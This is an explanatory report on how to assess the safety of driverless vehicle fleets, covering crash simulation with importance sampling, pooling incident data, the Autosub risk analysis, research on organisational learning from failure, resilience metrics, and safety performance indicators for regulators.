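Simulation can produce thousands of versions of an event like this, but very few will include a crash unless the simulation is modified. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million, so even very large datasets give noisy estimates. Engineers can address this with importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimates for that change.

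Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car then hits them one time in 100. The true crash rate is one per million encounters. Engineers would have to simulate about 50 million ordinary encounters to see 50 crashes. Instead, they can make the pedestrian step out in half of the encounters, which is 5,000 times the real frequency. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the pedestrian steps out 5,000 times and the car hits them about 50 times. Each crash then counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash:

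50 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in a million.

The engineers obtained the same estimate with one five-thousandth of the work. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends either this technique or splitting, in which the simulator copies each run that becomes dangerous and continues the copies separately.

The correction is only as accurate as the assumed frequency. If pedestrians near a school step out once in 2,000 encounters, the true crash rate there is five times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. The simulation also cannot sample events its designers left out. If simulated children appear only from behind parked cars, no run will include a girl getting out of a car in a queue.

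Recent simulators aim for more realistic traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a system that reproduces the statistics of natural driving, then makes crashes more frequent without biasing the estimated crash rate. The estimate is unbiased only if the simulated traffic matches real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) addresses one mismatch by adjusting how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crash types closely matches real statistics. The method assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. The close match is encouraging but is not an independent test, because the researchers tuned the simulator to produce it. Predicting the mix of crashes in a city whose data they had not used would be a harder test.

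Simulated drivers can also behave unrealistically in the last seconds before a crash. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that existing simulators often leave out people's emergency responses, which makes the collisions too aggressive. The paper's system, CrashSim, finds real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

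Waymo checks its simulator against a test track before each new driverless service, according to Kusano and colleagues. It re-enacts about 70 scenarios with mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists, and requires the simulation to predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. This requirement is sensible because it makes the simulator err on the side of caution. But the track tests cover only collisions with soft targets, and the programme does not test sensor failures or the risk that a car stopping suddenly causes a second crash. None of these checks compares a predicted crash rate with the rate a fleet later experienced on the road, which is the result a regulator would most want.

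### Pooling experience across operators

Airlines share far more of their experience than robotaxi companies do. Since 2007, American airlines have contributed flight-recorder data and voluntary safety reports to a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. The non-profit MITRE runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration, under agreements that prevent the agency from using the data to punish anyone. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the industry's. Analysts can also find places where terrain warnings cluster, even if each airline has had only one or two there.

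Driverless vehicle companies mostly share crash records. Waymo (2025) offers its crash data for download, with definitions and earlier versions, so that others can do their own research. This is good practice, but the data omits most near misses. The Safety Pool Initiative, which Kusano and colleagues mention, is a database through which organisations exchange driving scenarios. Scenarios are easier to share than raw recordings because a company can describe what other road users did without revealing how its own software works.

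To pool near-miss data, robotaxi companies would need common definitions and a count of each company's exposure. If one operator records every stop harder than 4 m/s² and another records only those harder than 6 m/s², the pooled rate means little.

Even with good definitions, one operator's experience may not apply to another's cars or streets. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburb of Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its engineers reused many test scenarios but found that the new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers added scenarios in which a person breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

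Failures are more useful to share than successes. If one company's cars drive a million miles in heavy rain without trouble, a competitor with different sensors learns little about its own cars. But after the Cruise collision, every other company could test within days what its own cars would do with a person underneath, even without knowing how common such accidents were.

### What a fleet of one can learn: Autosub

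An operator with a single vehicle has even less experience to draw on. In February 2005, the uncrewed, autonomous British research submarine Autosub2 disappeared beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. An inquiry could not establish the exact cause. Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, was due to go under the ice shelf at Pine Island Glacier, also in Antarctica, and its owners had to estimate the chance of losing it even though it had never been lost.

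Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (2010), based their estimate on the vehicle's history of 63 faults and incidents. They asked eight experts how likely each one would have been to cause the loss of the vehicle in a given environment. If a motor fails in open water, a ship usually has to collect the vehicle, but under an ice shelf the same fault could mean losing it permanently.

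The researchers then combined these judgements with the distance at which each fault had occurred. In simplified form, if *n* missions had got at least as far as the fault, and the experts gave it a probability *p* of causing a loss, the estimated chance of survival falls by a factor of

1 − *p* ÷ *n*.

Suppose a vehicle has made 20 missions. One had a fault at 5 km that the experts think would cause a loss under ice 80% of the time. Another had a fault at 40 km, a distance that only eight missions reached, and the experts give that one 40%. The estimated chance of surviving a 40 km mission is then

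(1 − 0.8 ÷ 20) × (1 − 0.4 ÷ 8) = 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 91%.

The crew can remove the risk from the early fault by running the vehicle in open water for the first 10 km and sending it under the ice only if nothing has gone wrong. By the same calculation, this raises the chance of surviving the rest of the mission to 95% and cuts the risk of loss by almost half.

This method's weakness is that it relies on opinion. The experts often disagreed widely, and they could judge only faults that had already occurred. Averaging their answers hides the disagreement, so an owner should also run the calculation with the most pessimistic judgements.

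In early 2009, Autosub3 returned from all six of its missions under the Pine Island ice. Six safe returns are compatible with a risk of loss of up to 39% per mission, so they did not show that the experts were right. But the engineers also learned from the list of faults which ones to fix before the vehicle went under the ice. A company with ten delivery robots could make the same kind of list and ask outside experts how dangerous each fault would be on a quiet pavement, at a busy crossing or on a railway line.

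## Assessing whether an organisation learns from failure

A list of faults like Autosub3's makes later missions safer only if people act on it, and keep acting on it after the engineers who wrote it have left. A regulator or board cannot tell from incident reports alone whether this is happening, because a company can write an excellent report and change nothing. Airlines and rocket launch companies and agencies have much longer records than driverless fleets, so researchers have used those records to test whether organisations learn from accidents.

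### Airlines and varied causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Their main analysis covers 1,781 airline-years, each being one airline in one year. They sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and calculated how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. The measure of variety is

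H = −Σ *p* × ln(*p*),

where *p* is the share of causes that belong to each type. An accident with three mechanical causes scores 0. An accident with one mechanical cause, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores ln(3), or about 1.1.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Airlines that had experienced more failures with a particular type of cause did not later have fewer failures of that type, except in accidents with a single cause.

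Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied accident causes make it harder for an airline to blame the pilot and stop there. One executive told them about two accidents in the same year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the second, a maintenance crew forgot to put covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The airline compared the two and realised that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

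Variety across events mainly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft. These airlines also had higher accident rates, so they had more room to improve. The large carriers with mixed fleets seemed to learn from the industry's experience instead. The effect of variety is also hard to separate from that of the number of failures. The analysis controlled for the number, but the two were closely correlated (0.82 for variety across events).

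### Rocket launches and a statistical trap

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared how organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn from failure and from success. They examined over 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. In Madsen and Desai's model, an organisation retained an estimated 89% of what it had learned from a failure one year later, but only 34% of what it had learned from a success.

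In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai illustrates the difference with two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little in response. After the same kind of failure destroyed Columbia, investigators recommended 29 changes.

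These estimates may be misleading. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual method can find learning in random data. The method uses the numbers of earlier successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. Suppose every launch has a 1% chance of failing, so no learning occurs. If the launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, each complete group is a run of successes that ends in one failure, because the next launch belongs to a new group. Within a group, the failure always comes after the largest number of successes, so the model estimates that successes make failure more likely. Because the overall failure rate is level, the model must offset this effect by estimating that failures make later failure less likely. In simulations with no learning, the method usually reported a statistically significant effect.

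The paper then applied a safer method to 111,719 liver transplants in the United States. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to do so too (about 1.8%, up from 1.1%). Deaths further back made no clear difference. But the test covered only the previous ten operations, or about three months at an average centre, and a thorough investigation can take longer.

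*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* names both the launch study and the airline study as using methods similar to those it criticises, but does not claim to refute them. The criticism weakens the launch study more, because that study used running totals of successes and failures. The airline study, by Haunschild and Sullivan, counted only the last three years of events, and the paper recommends a limited window as part of its remedy. The airline study's main finding also concerns the variety of failures rather than the number. The airline study is therefore better evidence, though it shows only a correlation.

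### How lessons fade

Even an organisation that learns may not stay careful. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. This extra caution declined over time.

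The researchers attribute the decline to staff turnover, reorganisation, new executives, investor pressure, and long periods without a serious error. Polidoro said that no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and innovation. However, patents and articles show where a company directs its attention and do not measure how safe its drugs are.

### What carries over to driverless fleets

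An airline has to teach a lesson to thousands of pilots and mechanics, some of whom will forget it or leave. A robotaxi company can install a fix in every car within days, and the fix stays there until someone changes the software. The estimate that launch organisations lose 11% of a lesson in a year therefore does not apply directly to software fixes.

People can still forget why the fix exists. An engineer who does not know the reason for a rule may remove it or leave it in place when it no longer makes sense. Waymo, for example, kept its confirmation rule for dark traffic lights too long.

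The airline results probably apply best to the people who run and support the cars. Varied experience was associated with fewer errors by pilots, ground crews, flight attendants and maintenance staff, but not with fewer failures caused by faulty equipment. Remote assistants, field crews and managers resemble those airline staff, while the driving software is closer to equipment.

A robotaxi company could still compare its failures, as the airline did with its two accidents. Waymo's cars drove into floodwater, into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses, and the company filed a separate recall for each problem. In all three cases, a car kept moving when it should have stopped. By reviewing the problems together, the company could examine whether the software or the managers who set its priorities give too much weight to keeping traffic moving. The answer may be no, but engineers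 who handle each recall separately are unlikely to consider the question.

### Why software engineers repeat failures

Driverless car companies are largely software organisations, so it matters how software engineers deal with failures. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers at a national space research centre, in a department that writes flight software and supports about 15 space missions. The researchers chose this department because they expected it to have good procedures, given how serious the consequences of failure are there. They also used five earlier interviews from defence, healthcare, manufacturing and car companies.

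None of the ten engineers described a consistent process for learning from failures. Eight said it was up to each engineer whether to write down a lesson, and half said lessons were not written down. The existing records were scattered among bug reports, comments on code changes, meeting notes, scientific papers and a wiki that few people used. The engineers tracked bugs to fix them, and rarely recorded what a bug implied for other projects.

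All ten had seen the same kinds of failure more than once. The most senior engineer recalled a distressed project manager phoning because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault as one that someone had fixed three months earlier.

The interviews suggest several reasons why people did not reuse lessons:

- They had little time, and project budgets often ran out before anyone could review what had gone wrong.
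- They could not find old records, or did not know that they existed.
- Colleagues left and took their knowledge with them. One engineer's senior colleague left soon after she joined.
- They relied on asking the most senior engineer, whom everyone named as the person to go to.
- Many believed that coding standards, tests and reviews already prevented repeat failures.

The five interviews at other organisations had similar findings. But the study is small, two of the ten engineers also co-wrote the paper, and the researchers did not measure how often failures recurred. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suggest that AI tools could search old records and warn engineers about relevant failures. This would help with scattered records, but not with lessons that nobody wrote down.

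An organisation can record a lesson without learning from it. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) analysed 13 published incident reports from companies such as GitHub, Cloudflare and Slack. The reports listed 50 lessons, but only 29 had a planned action. Some of the missing actions may appear in internal documents, and the companies may not have carried out every action they planned. The paper also describes a team that recorded the lesson "configuration is code" after a failure that affected millions of users, but whose engineers later could not agree on what the lesson required them to do.

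### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is meant to measure an organisation's abilities directly, without waiting for an accident. An assessor writes a set of questions for each of the four abilities, adapts them to the organisation, and rates the answers on a scale from "missing" to "excellent". Repeating the exercise later shows which abilities have improved. The questions below are examples for a driverless taxi company.

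| Ability | Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | What do you do when requests for help outnumber the assistants? | Call in more staff | Withdraw cars at a set queue length, as practised last month |
| Monitor | When did you last change the warning signs you watch? | Not since the service opened | After an incident that set off no alert |
| Learn | Which events do you investigate? | Crashes with injuries | Also events in which only luck prevented harm |
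| Anticipate | What would stop working if the fleet doubled? | Nobody has asked | A tested list of rules that depend on fleet size |

The grid depends on honest and well-informed answers. At the space research centre, the most senior engineer described using questionnaires to review failures and apply the lessons to new designs. No other engineer had mentioned the questionnaires, and he then admitted that people did not use them as they should. An assessor who interviewed only him might have given the department a high rating for learning.

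Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, point out another limitation of assessments like this one: they work only if the assessor has chosen the properties that make a system resilient. An operator could score well on all four questions above and still have no plan for a failure of the mobile network.

Fanas Rojas, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Evaluation of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Resilience Engineering*, tried the grid on an autonomous vehicle in the CARLA driving simulator. They tested software that steers a car along a set path and scored only its ability to respond, which was lower at higher speeds. The trial does not support their broad conclusion that the grid can successfully evaluate the safety of automated vehicles before accidents happen. A car predictably has more trouble following a path at higher speed, and steering accurately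 is closer to robustness than to resilience. The trial also left out the remote staff and managers, whose work the grid suits best.

### The resilience curve

A resilience curve shows how a system's performance falls during a disturbance and then recovers. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends the name "performance curve", because the curve normally shows performance rather than resilience. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, lists four kinds of measure that analysts take from the curve: the size of the loss, its duration, the speed of the fall or recovery, and the total loss, which is the area between the curve and normal performance.

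Suppose two robotaxi companies each normally complete 1,000 trips an hour, and a power cut hits both. Company A keeps its cars running while the queue for remote help grows. Company B immediately withdraws most of its cars.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in trips | From 100% to 40% in 1 hour | From 100% to 20% in half an hour |
| Time at the lowest level | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Return to 100% | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
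| Greatest loss | 60 points | 80 points |
| Total duration | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Speed of recovery | 20 points an hour | 53 points an hour |

If performance falls and recovers in straight lines, the area for Company A is

(½ × 1 × 60) + (2 × 60) + (½ × 3 × 60) = 240 percentage-point hours,

and for Company B it is

(½ × 0.5 × 80) + (2 × 80) + (½ × 1.5 × 80) = 240.

Each company lost 2.4 hours of normal service, or 2,400 trips. Company A's service fell less at its worst point, while Company B recovered faster. These figures don't show that Company A's cars were blocking ambulances while they waited for help. The choice of what to measure can decide which company does better. If the curve showed the share of streets free of stopped robotaxis instead of trips, Company B would probably do much better than Company A.

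It is also hard to tell from real data exactly when a recovery begins and ends. Analysts often mark these points by hand, so two people can get different results from the same event. In *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026) trained machine-learning models on 457 simulated wireless network failures to mark the points automatically. Their best models estimated the overall resilience measures to within about 1% for networks and 2% to 10% for a simulated airport, which was not in the training data.

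Performance in the network simulations always returned to its old level and stayed there, so the researchers treated the last stage, adaptation, as normal operation. This was reasonable for their data, but it means the method cannot show whether a system learned anything from the disturbance. An analyst needs at least two performance curves from similar events to assess learning, and even then a shallower dip in the second curve may only mean that the second power cut was smaller.

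In a related example from Halekotte and colleagues, dikes hold back a flood, so the pumps behind them never have to run and the curve contains no information about the pumps. Similarly, a company whose cars cope with a power cut has not shown that they would cope with an earthquake. Halekotte and colleagues recommend using many curves from different kinds of event. For a fleet, most of these would have to come from drills and simulations.

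There is no good evidence yet that either the grid or the curve predicts accidents. Fanas Rojas and colleagues did not compare their scores with accidents, and Strzoda and colleagues tested only how accurately their models measured the curve. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) add in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* that there is no agreed way to quantify a system's return to performance. To test the grid, researchers would have to score many operators and then compare their accident rates over several years, but there are too few driverless operators for that today. A high score should therefore not count as evidence that a fleet is safe, though a low score is still a good reason to ask questions.

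### Safety performance indicators

Koopman helped to write UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products that was first published in 2020. A developer who follows it writes a safety case, an argument made up of claims and the evidence for them. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a limit to one of those claims. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim may be false, and the developer has to find out why and correct the system or the safety case, even if nobody was hurt.

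For example, when Uber tested its cars in 2018, it assumed that operators watched the road. A suitable indicator would have been the share of driving time each operator spent looking down, with a limit of perhaps 5%. On the night of the Tempe crash, the operator was far over that limit. If she had also been over it on earlier shifts, reviewing the camera footage would have revealed the breach before anyone died.

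The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus no more than once in 10,000 encounters, and its fleet has 3,000 encounters a week. If the true rate is exactly at that limit, the expected number is 0.3 a week, and the chance of two or more in one week is

1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 4%.

Requiring a review after two violations in a week would then cause one or two unnecessary reviews in a school year. If a faulty update raised the true rate to 1.65 violations a week, there would be about a 49% chance of triggering a review each week, so the company would usually discover the problem within two weeks. Detecting it that early seems to justify the unnecessary reviews.

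Indicators protect only against the failure of claims that somebody has written down and can measure. If no claim mentions burst water mains, no indicator will cover them. A company can also avoid breaching a limit by relaxing it, so a regulator should ask to see every past change to the limits and the reason for each.

Even so, indicators seem more useful for judging learning than the grid or the curve. When a measurement crosses its limit, staff have to re-examine a particular assumption, the step organisations most often skip when they fix a fault.

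### Checks for a regulator or board

A regulator or board could make the following checks with records that a well-run operator should already have.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How long do failures go unnoticed? | The date of the earliest event in the old logs, and the date someone at the company first recognised the problem | Police, schools or journalists usually notice first |
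| Do failures return after a fix? | Failures per encounter before and after, with the cause and software version for each | The company counts only failures from the cause it fixed |
| Do lessons lead to action? | A person responsible, a completion date and a test result for every lesson | Many lessons have no action, or the actions are overdue |
| Has a lesson changed an assumption? | Old and new versions of the safety case, showing which claims staff withdrew or rewrote | Every failure led to a patch and none to a new claim |
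| Can new staff find old lessons? | A recently hired engineer looks up the reason for a two-year-old rule while the assessor watches | The engineer has to ask a senior colleague |
| Is attention fading? | Safety staffing, hours of testing and overdue actions for each quarter since the last serious failure | Overdue actions increase as the fleet expands |

The first check requires searching old logs, because the first event a company noticed may not be the first that happened. The school bus violations in Atlanta, for example, began months before Waymo's monitoring detected its first known case.

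An operator that rarely looks for failures will seem to have few repeat failures, and its records may show no delay in noticing them. The assessor should therefore start with events that others recorded, such as police notices, fire department complaints and school-bus videos. The operator should show when each event in a random sample of perhaps 30 entered its own records and what staff did about it. If ten of the 30 are missing from those records, the operator's other figures probably leave out many failures too.
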